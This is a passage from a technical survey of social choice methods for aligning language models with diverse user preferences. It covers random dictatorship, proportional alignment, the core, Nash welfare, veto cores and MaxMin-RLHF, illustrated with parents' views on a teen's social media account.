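On a single prompt, a lottery can replace turn-taking. *Random dictatorship* picks one user at random, with equal probability, and gives that user's favourite answer. Each answer's probability then equals the share of users who rank it first. In the example, the policy gives a with probability 0.45, b with 0.35 and c with 0.20, and never gives d. The sudden switch near a tie disappears, because a 51 to 49 split among users produces a 51 to 49 split in the answers.

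Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. If the draw picks someone else, a user's report has no effect, and if it picks that user, naming their true favourite is best. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only rules under which nobody can gain by lying and which never choose an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. The theorem allows some users a higher chance of being picked, so a developer who wants to treat users alike must give them equal chances. It also implies that users can sometimes gain by lying under maximal lotteries.

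*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that one model can give everyone the same expected utility as drawing a dictator at random and deploying that person's ideal model. The proof assumes that the system chooses between two actions at a time and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A single list of numbers, called the model's *impact*, then determines how much everyone gains from the model on average. Any average of achievable impacts is itself achievable, at least to arbitrary precision, so one model can match the average impact of the possible dictators' ideal models. The result depends on the weighted-sum assumption, which much of the theory of RLHF also makes.

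In a language model, a single draw has to determine the whole answer. Peters discusses merging several models by letting them vote on each token (a word or fragment of a word), and notes that models with more weight could overrule the others mid-sentence. Similarly, if a policy drew a new dictator for every word, its answer might begin by refusing the daughter her account and end by granting it.

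### Proportionality in part

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, turn exact proportionality into a matter of degree. Let w(y) be the share of users whose favourite answer is y, and π(y) the probability that the policy gives y. The policy satisfies *population-proportional alignment* (PPA) at level α if

π(y) ≥ α × w(y) for every answer y.

At α = 1, only random dictatorship qualifies, because the probabilities must add up to one. At α = 0.5, an answer that 20 percent of users like best must appear at least 10 percent of the time. In the example, both the maximal lottery and fully optimized RLHF always give d, so they qualify only at α = 0. Kim and colleagues group users by favourite answer alone, so two users with the same favourite are in the same group even if they disagree about everything else.

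In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a related criterion, *group preference matching*. As Kim and colleagues summarize it, the policy must reproduce each group's distribution of preferences over responses, weighted by the group's share of the population. The idea extends earlier work on a single distribution of preferences, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, in which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that the standard algorithm is itself biased and called the problem "preference collapse".

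Group preference matching can give some weight to second choices. If every group's distribution puts all its weight on its favourite, the result is random dictatorship. If each group puts 70 percent on its favourite and 30 percent on the trial (d), the policy gives d 30 percent of the time and a, b and c about 32, 25 and 14 percent. But a developer would need to know each group's distribution. According to Kim and colleagues, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* contains no algorithm that satisfies the criterion.

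### Why comparisons do not reveal favourites

Random dictatorship uses only each user's favourite answer, but a developer cannot work out the shares of favourites from pairwise comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations that choose among three answers. Both produce the same comparisons, but in one population each answer is the favourite of a third of users, while in the other the shares are two thirds, zero and one third.

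The four answers about the social media account have the same problem. Consider a different population of parents:

| Share | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | d, b, c, a |
| 0.35 | a, b, d, c |
| 0.10 | a, d, b, c |
| 0.20 | c, d, a, b |

These parents produce the same six majorities as groups A, B and C, with the same percentages. For instance, 65 percent still prefer a to b and 80 percent still prefer b to c. But b is now nobody's favourite, and 35 percent of users like the trial best. Random dictatorship would give b 35 percent of the time in the original population and never in this one. In other populations with the same comparisons, the share who like d best can be anywhere from 0 to 55 percent.

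Comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose favourite is y prefers y to each of the other answers, so the share of such users cannot exceed the share who prefer y to z, for any z. The tightest of these limits is y's result against its strongest opponent, which Kim and colleagues call u:

u(y) = the smallest P(y over z) among all other answers z.

The algorithm makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit, so π(y) = u(y)/U, where U is the sum of all the limits. Since u(y) is at least w(y), π(y) is at least w(y)/U. The policy therefore satisfies PPA with α = 1/U.

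| Answer | Worst result, u | Share who like it best | Probability under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (no) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.290 |
| b (yes) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.226 |
| c (questions only) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.129 |
| d (trial) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.355 |

The limits add up to 1.55, which guarantees α = 0.645. Each of the three groups receives exactly that fraction of its share, and the rest of the probability goes to d, the compromise trial. This is equivalent to using random dictatorship 64.5 percent of the time and choosing the trial 35.5 percent of the time. Nobody ranks the trial first, but the algorithm has to allow for the possibility that 55 percent of users do.

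A developer can calculate 1/U from the comparisons before deploying the policy. With two answers, the limits equal the true shares and α is 1. With more, the guarantee depends on how often the answers beat one another. Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 evaluators whose rankings varied widely around a common order, and found an average guarantee of 0.336 for 20 answers. Picking among 20 answers at random guarantees only 0.05.

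No algorithm that works from comparisons can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its share in every population, where M is the number of responses. Suppose users split evenly on every pair of responses. Any policy must give some response a probability of at most 1/M, but half the users may rank that response first and the other half last. Its share would then be 1/2, and it would receive at most (1/M)/(1/2) = 2/M of that share. With 1,000 possible responses, this worst-case ceiling is 0.002.

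### Resistance to manipulation and a dial towards the majority

Groups can gain by lying under this algorithm, but only up to a limit. A group already gives its own favourite the best possible result by ranking it first. Its remaining option is to report rankings that lower the limits of other answers, and those limits cannot fall below the shares of users who honestly like these answers best. For a group with share w, Kim and colleagues derive a maximum of

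u/(u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w)/2

for the probability of its favourite. In the example, group A can raise a from 29 to 37.5 percent by ranking the trial last. The lie takes probability away from d, so it pays only if x is below about 0.49.

The Borda rule offers no such protection. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 percent of evaluators rank three answers 1, 2, 3, 45 percent rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 1 has the highest Borda score. If the 45 percent falsely rank answer 1 last, answer 2 wins, and a policy that always gives the winning answer switches from answer 1 to their favourite.

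Some developers may want proportionality but also want to favour answers with broad support. For them, Kim and colleagues make the probabilities proportional to u(y) × exp(βu(y)), where β is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. At β = 0, this is the policy in the table. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the answer with the largest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. With β = 10, the policy in the example gives d about 72 percent of the time and c less than 1 percent. Developers cannot fully satisfy both aims, because a policy that always gives the majority winner leaves no share for other groups' answers.

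### Film rankings and a small language model

Kim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and trained their method alongside RLHF and NLHF. They measured α and the *win rate*, the probability that an evaluator prefers the policy's film to one picked at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
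|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional algorithm, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Proportional algorithm, largest β | 0.778 | 0 |

A win rate counts how many people prefer the chosen film, so any policy that sometimes recommends a minority's favourite will score lower. The lower win rate at β = 0 is therefore not a defect in itself. Groups also gained much less by misreporting their rankings under the proportional algorithm. At β = 1, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by less than 0.001 on average, compared with 0.012 under NLHF and 0.061 under RLHF.

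Kim and colleagues describe their limits on the film shares as meaningfully tight because u averaged 0.189. But with 20 films the true shares average 0.05, so the limits averaged nearly four times the true shares. They imply a guarantee of only about 0.26. The policy did better in practice, but a developer who didn't know the true shares could not have counted on that.

The tests on a language model are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. One test asked ten questions about favourite colours, with ten colours to choose from and 1,000 simulated evaluators. Two other tests used 52,000 prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and two artificial groups, with 80 and 20 percent of the population. In the first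 of these, one group wanted explanations for schoolchildren and the other wanted explanations for PhD students. In the second, one group wanted friendly replies and the other wanted unfriendly ones.

| Test | α at β = 0 | α at β = 1 | α under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

α is highest at β = 0 in every test, as it should be, but the scores are poor. A policy that picked one of the ten colours at random would score at least 0.1, because it would pick each colour 10% of the time and no colour can be the favourite of more than 100% of people. In the tests with two groups, α should be 1 in theory, and tossing a coin between the two kinds of reply would score 0.625.

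Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall for the Alpaca prompts. Kim and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to sort the replies into the two kinds, and they acknowledge that its errors obscured the effect of β. Such errors can't explain the result for colours, because there they read each answer's probability directly from the model. The trained model still fell well short of the proportional target, as Peters had warned might happen. Kim and colleagues call their findings initial evidence and regard measuring α in language models as an open problem.

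### Compromises and duplicates

PPA counts only first choices, which can make it inefficient. If x is 0.9, all three groups would be much happier with the trial (d) every time than with random dictatorship, which gives them expected utilities of 0.49, 0.37 and 0.25. The algorithm gives d some probability only because the comparisons leave users' favourites uncertain. If the developers asked every user to name a favourite, they would learn that nobody likes d best. With this better data, they could raise α to 1, which would reduce d's probability to zero and, if x is 0.9, leave every group worse off.

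Users who share a second choice have no claim under PPA either, no matter how many of them there are. The core, which the next section covers, takes such coalitions into account. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion ignores lower-ranked preferences and leave an extension to future work.

Duplicated answers cause a different distortion. If 60 percent of users prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another, the algorithm gives the answers 60 and 40 percent of the probability. Suppose the majority's answer is then replaced by two copies, which each user is equally likely to rank in either order. Each copy wins half of its comparisons with the other copy and 60 percent of those with the minority's answer, so its limit is the lower figure, 0.5. The minority's answer keeps its limit of 0.4. Dividing by the total of 1.4 gives the majority's position about 71 percent of the probability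 and the minority's 29 percent. If the minority's answer is duplicated instead, the minority's position gets 57 percent and overtakes the majority's. These figures were calculated for this report and don't come from Kim and colleagues.

Under random dictatorship, adding a copy of an answer doesn't change the total share for that advice, because users who like both copies equally divide their first choices between them. Estimating shares from comparisons causes the problem. In the example, adding a second wording of the flat no raises the share for that advice from 29 to 45 percent and lowers the share for b from 23 to 17.5 percent. Developers could merge paraphrases before calculating the limits, but as with the Borda rule, they would need a way to measure how similar two answers are.

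### A lottery for the person who asks

In a parliament, voters from a small party keep their representatives for the whole term. A parent who asks a chatbot one question gets a single draw. Assuming that users from every group are equally likely to ask, the policies lead to these results:

| Policy | Favourite answer | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 45% | 0% | 20% | 35% |
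| Always d | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 37% | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| Kim and colleagues' algorithm, β = 0 | 24% | 35% | 20% | 20% |

Random dictatorship gives fewer users their favourite answer than a policy that always says no, and it gives nearly a third of users the answer they like least. The argument for it is that each group's chance of getting its favourite answer is proportional to its size. That argument is reasonable for emojis or the tone of a reply, but weaker when the wrong advice could do lasting harm, because the person who receives it doesn't benefit from other people getting the answers they wanted.

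Randomness also makes a system inconsistent. Two parents of the same child could ask the same question and receive opposite answers. A developer could draw once for each user and keep the result, but an unlucky user would then always get answers based on another group's preferences. Dividing the prompts among the groups avoids random draws, so everyone who types the same prompt can get the same answer. But a group may win on prompts it hardly cares about and lose on the ones that matter most to it, since approval votes do not record how much each prompt matters to a group.

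### Can comparisons show whether people want proportionality?

Users' comparisons might settle the matter if developers could tell from them whether users value proportional treatment. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that this can be impossible. In a comparison, a user judges what the system should do in one case, whereas proportionality is a property of everything the system does. A member of group A may believe that all three groups should get their share of the answers and still choose a over b in every comparison of the two.

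Flanigan and Si model a single person who judges whole decision rules, each of which assigns an output to every possible case. To answer a question about one case, the person has to combine what they would want under every assumption about the other cases. Suppose a system must give two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to Ann or Ben, and the person wants each to receive one. If Ben gets the other good, this one should go to Ann, and vice versa. These two considerations cancel, so the person's wish for equal shares does not affect their answers. Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no number of comparisons can reveal how much the person cares about proportionality, even to a researcher who suspects that they do.

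When the considerations do not cancel exactly, the answers can mislead. Suppose the person wants Ann to receive 60 percent and Ben 40, and measures unfairness by the sum of the squared gaps from these targets. Unfairness is 0.02 if each gets one good, 0.32 if Ann gets both, and 0.72 if Ben gets both. Giving a good to Ann therefore reduces unfairness by 0.70 if Ben gets the other, while giving it to Ben reduces unfairness by only 0.30 if Ann gets the other. A person who averages over the two possibilities for the other good favours Ann both times. A standard learning method can fit these answers perfectly with a preference for always choosing Ann, which leaves Ben with nothing even though the person most wanted each of them to get one good.

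These results assume that people answer without knowing what the system does elsewhere, and that they give every possibility equal weight. Someone who knows that a chatbot nearly always sides with the majority might choose differently to restore the balance. The theory also covers only rules that never randomize, and its examples are much simpler than a language model. But collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not close the gap that the theory identifies, because the gap comes from the questions themselves. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly what they want from the system as a whole, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons.

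## Can a policy be acceptable to every group that might object?

Proportional shares protect favourite answers but don't account for complaints that several groups have in common. Other criteria address these joint complaints by specifying what a *coalition* of a given size may demand. A coalition is any set of users, whether or not they belong to the same group.

### Blocking and the core

Let w(S) be the share of all users who belong to coalition S, and u_i(p) the expected utility that member i gets from policy p. The coalition *blocks* p if there is a policy q such that

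w(S) × u_i(q) ≥ u_i(p) for every member i of S,

and the left side is strictly larger for at least one member. The *core* is the set of policies that no coalition blocks. The factor w(S) limits what a coalition can demand. A coalition with 45 percent of the users controls 45 percent of the probability, and it has a complaint only if it could do better with that part alone, even if the other 55 percent gave its members nothing.

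Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, use this definition for goods that a whole community shares. They contrast it with a version based on the economist Foley's work, in which a deviating coalition receives its share of the resources instead of having its utility scaled down. The two versions are equivalent for a lottery over answers, because 45 percent of the probability yields 45 percent of the expected utility.

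In the example of the 13-year-old's social media account, suppose the policy always gives the trial (d), which is worth x to every group. If x = 0.3, group A blocks the policy, because it could put its 45 percent of the probability on the flat no (a) and get 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. Group B blocks it too, since it could get 0.35 from its own favourite. The policy is in the core only when x is at least 0.45, because then no group or combination of groups can do better on its own.

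Groups can also block a policy by uniting behind a shared second choice. At x = 0.9, groups B and C together have 55 percent of the users. If they put their combined probability on the trial, each would get 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Random dictatorship gives them only 0.37 and 0.25, so they block it.

### The Nash optimum

A policy in the core always exists, and the standard way to find one is to maximize *Nash welfare*, the product of the groups' utilities, each raised to the power of that group's share. This is the same as maximizing the sum of w_i × log u_i(p) over all groups i, where w_i is the group's share.

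The proof that the best policy by this measure, p, lies in the core follows the steps that Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, use for a related criterion. Suppose coalition S blocks p with some policy q. Users in the same group have the same utilities, so S can be taken to consist of whole groups. Dividing the blocking condition by w(S) × u_i(p) shows that u_i(q)/u_i(p) is at least 1/w(S) for every group in S, and more than that for one of them. Weighting these ratios by group share and adding them up gives

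sum over groups in S of w_i × u_i(q)/u_i(p) > w(S) × 1/w(S) = 1.

Now move a small amount of probability from p towards q. The logarithm of Nash welfare changes at the rate

sum over all groups of w_i × u_i(q)/u_i(p) − 1.

This is positive because the groups in S contribute more than 1 and the other groups contribute at least zero. Nash welfare would then rise, which contradicts the choice of p, so no coalition blocks p.

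The example has these Nash optima:

| x | a (no) | b (yes) | c (questions only) | d (trial) | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.458 | 0.368 | 0.174 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.220 |
| 0.4 | 0.187 | 0.101 | 0 | 0.712 | 0.482 | 0.386 | 0.303 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At x = 0.3, the Nash optimum is close to random dictatorship, and each group gets 1.1 times its share. The optimum includes the trial once x passes 0.367 and gives only the trial when x reaches 0.47. At x = 0.4, group C never gets its favourite answer, but it is better off than at x = 0.3 because the policy gives the trial so often. When x is between 0.45 and 0.47, a policy that always gives d is in the core but is not the Nash optimum, so the core can contain policies other than the Nash optimum.

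Economists reach the same policy through prices. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, each group receives a budget equal to its share and faces its own price for every answer. At these prices, all groups choose the same policy as the best they can afford, and their payments cover the full cost of every answer in it. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) relies on a theorem that these equilibria are exactly the policies with maximum Nash welfare. At x = 0.3, group A pays 91 percent of the cost of the flat no, and group C, which prefers that answer to b, pays the other 9 percent. The trial gets no probability because each group would pay only 27 percent of its cost, for a total of 82 percent.

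Developers who compute the optimum numerically will only get close to it, but according to *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025), a policy with nearly maximal Nash welfare comes correspondingly close to satisfying the core.

Much of this depends on letting the policy randomize its answers. At x = 0.3, no policy that always gives the same answer is in the core, because B blocks a, C blocks b, A blocks c, and both A and B block d. For public goods that cannot be divided or drawn by lot, Fain and colleagues report that even approximating the maximum Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, and that approximations lose the fairness guarantees.

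### Where is zero?

The core does not require a common scale of utility, but it does require a meaningful zero. If all of group A's utilities double, both sides of its blocking condition double, so A objects to the same policies as before. Now suppose x is 0.3 and all of A's utilities rise by 1. Always giving the trial is then worth 1.3 to A, and its favourite answer is worth 2. A's share of the probability would bring it only 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, so A no longer has a complaint, even though its preferences between policies haven't changed.

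In the example, zero is the utility of a group's last choice. A developer could instead set zero at the utility of getting no answer, and the core would then include different policies. Comparisons and Bradley-Terry scores cannot determine where zero should be, so to apply the core, a developer would have to ask users how much they value each answer and what they are comparing it with.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

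The *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, avoids both problems by using only rankings. Every coalition may rule out a number of options in proportion to its size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the exact rule. With m options, a coalition with share w has

⌈m × w⌉ − 1

vetoes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The coalition blocks an option if its members all prefer every option in some set B to it, and the coalition has enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside B.

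With four answers, the coalitions in the example have these vetoes:

| Coalition | Share | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 1 |
| B | 0.35 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 3 |
| A and C | 0.65 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.55 | 2 |
| Everybody | 1.00 | 3 |

Group B ranks the flat no (a) last and has the one veto needed to eliminate it, so it blocks a. Group A blocks c in the same way. Group C ranks b last but is too small to have a veto. However, A and C both prefer a and d to b, and together they have the two vetoes needed to eliminate b and c, so they block b.

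That leaves d, the trial. Each group prefers only one answer to d, and no two groups prefer the same one. A group would therefore have to eliminate three answers by itself to block d, and no group can do that. So d is the only answer in the proportional veto core, whatever the value of x.

Moulin proved that the proportional veto core is never empty. He also proved that any other rule that gives coalitions vetoes based only on their size either leaves at least as many options or sometimes leaves none. Ianovski and Kondratev found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the core, so a developer does not have to check every coalition. They also propose a method for choosing a single option from it, in which all voters simultaneously "eat" their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. The last option to disappear wins, which in the example is again d.

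Ianovski and Kondratev illustrate the case for vetoes with 100 people choosing among three options. Sixty people most prefer an option that the other forty rank last, and everyone ranks a second option first or second. The forty can block the majority's favourite, so the second option wins. Ianovski and Kondratev think the majority's favourite would make sense when electing a president, who cannot govern against most of the public, but the second option would be better when choosing a meeting time or settling an armed conflict. Choosing a chatbot's advice seems closer to choosing a meeting time, since the advice doesn't need majority support to work and people have to live with the answer they get.

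The veto core often rules out little. When many voters rank a few options at random, it contains half the options on average. Voters can also sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. No group in the example can, because other groups block its favourite whatever it reports, and the trial is its second choice.

To compute the veto core, a developer would need whole rankings from individual users. Comparisons are not enough, because the veto core depends on which users hold several preferences at once. The alternative population of parents in the previous section produces the same comparisons as groups A, B and C. In that population, only 30 percent prefer both a and d to b, which is too few to block b, so b and d are both in the veto core.

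### Counting the options

Veto rights also depend on the list of options. Suppose the list contains four wordings of the flat no, and each user likes all four equally. There are now seven options, and group A has three vetoes. Group A prefers all four wordings to the trial (d) and can eliminate the other three options, so it blocks the trial. Nobody can block the flat no any more, so repeating one answer has reversed the outcome even though users' preferences haven't changed.

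This is a serious difficulty for language models, which can produce an almost unlimited number of answers. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) adapt the veto core to this setting by replacing the list with a probability distribution over statements. Their algorithm samples statements and voters and, with high probability, returns a statement in the approximate veto core. They also prove that no algorithm can do this with fewer queries. But the result now depends on the distribution, as it previously depended on the list. If the flat no makes up more than 55 percent of the distribution, group A can again block the trial. Whoever chooses the model that generates the statements therefore influences which coalitions have enough vetoes.

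### Vetoes over whole policies

The veto core selects d even at x = 0.2, where always giving d is inefficient, because the criterion compares only single answers, not lotteries over them.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, treat the policies themselves as the options. They study systems that make a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. Each person has a reward function over situations and actions. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and all the achievable descriptions form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, and a person's expected reward from that policy is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates.

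There are infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues measure sets of policies by volume instead of counting them. A coalition with share w of the users blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some region to that policy, and the region fills at least 1 − w + ε of the polytope's volume, where ε is a small tolerance. Multiplying one person's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which regions they prefer, so rewards don't need a common scale or a meaningful zero.

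They show that some policy always meets this condition, using a proof that Chaudhury and colleagues developed for another machine-learning problem. For each of the n people in turn, the algorithm cuts off roughly 1/n of the original volume, removing the policies that are worst for that person. It finds each cut by binary search, and the number of volume calculations per person grows only with log(1/ε). It then picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward, which guarantees that no other policy is better for everyone.

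For a single prompt with four answers, the polytope is a tetrahedron that contains every lottery over a, b, c and d. Ignoring ε, a policy that always gives d survives the vetoes exactly when it is efficient, which requires x to be at least 0.367. Below that value, all three groups prefer some of the same lotteries to it, so together they block it. At x = 0.4, group A prefers 40 percent of all lotteries to this policy but would need 55 percent to block it. Under the ordinary core, A's objection would succeed. Volume-based vetoes therefore make it easier for the compromise to survive than the core does, but they give less protection to a large group with a strong favourite.

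Alamdari and colleagues also study *quantile fairness*, which requires that each person like the policy at least as much as some fixed fraction of all policies. They prove that some policy always meets this standard for a fraction of 1/e, or about 37 percent of the polytope, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed.

Their experiments simulate inspectors who monitor five warehouses on behalf of people who care about different warehouses. With ten people, the policy that maximized the quantile guarantee had a Gini index (a measure of inequality, where zero is perfect equality) of 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the policy that maximized total reward. The setup favours their approach because they deliberately gave people reward scales of different sizes, which distort total reward but do not affect volumes. They did not test the veto core.

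Computation is the main obstacle. In the simulation, which had 243 situations, six actions and at most ten people, evaluating 500,000 random policies took up to two hours per instance on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, situations and actions. In a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a separate situation, so for now the method could work only on a short list of complete answers.

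### A core policy that writes word by word

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the ordinary core in a setting closer to text generation, building statements meant to reflect a group's differing opinions. It treats writing as a tree in which each branch is a possible next token and each complete path is a statement. A separate language model represents each person, for instance one prompted with that person's written opinion. A statement's utility to a person is the probability that their model would write it.

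Blair and Larson find the lottery over complete statements with the highest Nash welfare, then convert it into a rule for choosing tokens. The probability of each next token is the total probability of all statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all statements that begin with the text so far. They prove that generating text by this rule reproduces the lottery exactly, so the policy is in the core. The policy also avoids answers that change sides mid-sentence, because the lottery contains only complete statements.

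They checked the result on an artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. Random vectors represented the tokens and the people, and a single number set the polarization. At zero, each person's model gives all tokens equal probability, and as the number rises, the model puts more probability on the tokens that person prefers. For every coalition, a linear program found the largest factor by which the coalition could multiply each member's utility using only its own share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the coalition blocks the policy.

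As the population became more polarized, the Nash policy stayed at exactly 1, while a policy that picked statements uniformly at random became steadily easier to block. The utilitarian policy, which always wrote the statement with the highest total utility, became highly blockable. This agrees with the theory, since a single statement can leave some people with almost nothing, while a lottery can give everyone something. But the theorem guarantees the Nash policy's result, so the experiment mainly shows how badly the other policies do.

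This is hard to apply to a deployed chatbot because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with length. Even two choices at each of 50 steps would give about 10^15 statements. Blair and Larson suggest reducing this number by choosing blocks of several tokens at a time, but the policy is then in the core only relative to the statements that remain. They prove that the loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the blocks exclude a statement that everyone values.

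The utilities are also doubtful. Blair and Larson compared model probabilities with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion. The correlation rose when the model saw more of a person's written opinion, but they still call it somewhat low. A product of token probabilities shrinks with every additional token, so a longer statement can get a lower utility even if people agree with it just as much. If the utilities are wrong, a policy can be in the core according to the calculation while real groups have justified complaints.

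For cases that need one statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person. Their search outperformed the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts group statements and puts them to a vote. However, they scored all the methods by the measure their own search optimizes, and they have no fairness guarantee for single statements. They recommend using their algorithms' output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

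### Representation instead of satisfaction

Caiata and colleagues question whether a coalition's objections should be based on utility. They study a system that repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives everyone some reward. A person's *decision share* is the probability that the system chooses their favourite option, or one of their favourites if several tie. The *procedural core* is defined like the ordinary core, but with decision shares in place of utilities.

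Any policy in the procedural core can provably be divided into equal parts, one per person, with each part assigned only to that person's favourites. If everyone has a single favourite, only random dictatorship qualifies. For every x in the example, random dictatorship is therefore the only policy in the procedural core, although the ordinary core excludes it when x exceeds 0.367.

The two notions differ when, for example, one of two people gets a utility of 1 from the first option and 0.99 from the second, and the other gets 0 and 1. The Nash optimum always chooses the second option. The first person loses almost nothing but never gets their favourite, so under the procedural core they block the policy. Caiata and colleagues accept this result, arguing that a good second choice can compensate for lost utility but not substitute for an equal say. They cite research in which people objected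 to procedures that had ignored them even when the outcome was in their favour.

Equal representation reduced total utility only slightly in 7,776 simulated cases, where the procedurally fair policies achieved 97 percent of the highest possible total on average. But in many of these cases people had several favourites, and in some every option was everyone's favourite, so there was often little conflict to resolve. In the example at x = 0.9, random dictatorship achieves only 44 percent of the highest possible total.

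The argument is also weaker when people would willingly compromise. Groups B and C might both want to put their shares toward the trial. Caiata and colleagues' definition does not allow this, and they reply that such a deal trades representation for a better outcome. But if the aim is to respect people's voice, it is hard to justify forbidding them to make this trade with their own shares.

### When users cannot leave

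The core comes from cooperative game theory, where a coalition can sometimes carry out a threat to leave. If residents pool money for public projects, a dissatisfied neighbourhood might withdraw its contribution and spend it locally. A group of chatbot users cannot withdraw a 45 percent share of the policy and use it separately. Group A can accept the policy or switch to another system, if one exists. A rival chatbot that always says no would give A a utility of 1, compared with 0.495 under the Nash optimum. So a policy in the core may still lose users, and users may all stay with a policy outside the core if they have no alternative.

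The best reply is that the core tests whether groups get what they are entitled to, and doesn't predict whether they will leave. If every user has an equal claim on how the policy behaves, a coalition with 45 percent of the users is entitled to 45 percent of the probability. If the coalition could make its members better off using only that share, the policy gives them less than they are entitled to, whether or not they could ever leave. This also explains why the test leaves out the rival chatbot, since no group is entitled to the whole policy.

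On this view, the core is convincing only to the extent that people have equal claims. Its definition gives everyone the same weight regardless of how much they have at stake, but parents whose children have already been harmed online might deserve more weight than parents who are merely curious. Lacking a justified complaint is also not the same as consenting. Blair and Larson describe a lottery in the core as one that everybody has implicitly agreed to, which claims too much when nobody has asked the users and some of them will receive the answer they like least. Under the Nash optimum at x = 0.3, 31 percent of the parents who ask receive their least preferred answer, assuming that all groups are equally likely to ask.

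## Do welfare rules protect small groups?

The core excludes some policies but can leave several, so developers still need a training objective. One approach is to learn a separate reward model for each group and train a single policy to maximize a *welfare function*, which combines the groups' utilities into one number. One example is Nash welfare, whose optimum always lies in the core. With other welfare functions, a small group's share can range from almost nothing to much more than it gets under Nash welfare.

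### Four training targets

Let w_g be a group's share, u_g(p) its expected utility from policy p, and u_g* the highest expected utility that any policy could give it. Developers could aim for any of these targets, usually with a KL penalty added:

- Utilitarian sum: maximize the sum over all groups of w_g × u_g(p).
- Nash welfare: maximize the product over all groups of u_g(p) raised to the power w_g.
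- Maximin: maximize the smallest u_g(p).
- Minimum-maximum regret: minimize the largest u_g* − u_g(p), which is the amount by which a group falls short of its own ideal.

For the question about the 13-year-old's social media account, the targets lead to these policies at x = 0.3:

| Target | Policy | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | always a | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
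| Nash welfare | a 46%, b 37%, c 17% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Maximin | a, b and c equally often | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Minimum-maximum regret | a, b and c equally often | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The utilitarian sum is 0.47 for the flat no (a), 0.395 for b, 0.235 for c and x for the trial (d). A utilitarian policy always gives a when x is below 0.47 and always gives d when x is above 0.47. At x = 0.3, group A's gain outweighs the losses of the other two groups.

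The maximin policy is an equal lottery over a, b and c when x is below 0.367, and always gives d when x is above that. Minimizing the maximum regret leads to the same policy here because every group's ideal has a utility of 1, so the group with the lowest utility also has the largest regret.

The formulas for maximin and regret do not include group shares, so group C would get its favourite answer a third of the time under either rule even if it had only 1 percent of the users.

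### MaxMin-RLHF

Much of the later work on maximin training builds on a method from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first prove a theorem about why a single reward model falls short. Fitting one model to everybody's comparisons averages the groups' choice probabilities in proportion to their shares, so the fitted rewards differ from those of any distinctive group. The theorem turns this difference into a lower bound on the *alignment gap*, which is how much worse a group does under the RLHF policy than under a policy trained for that group alone. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, then for group u

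gap ≥ β² × λ × ε × (1 − w_u) / (64 × L × D²).

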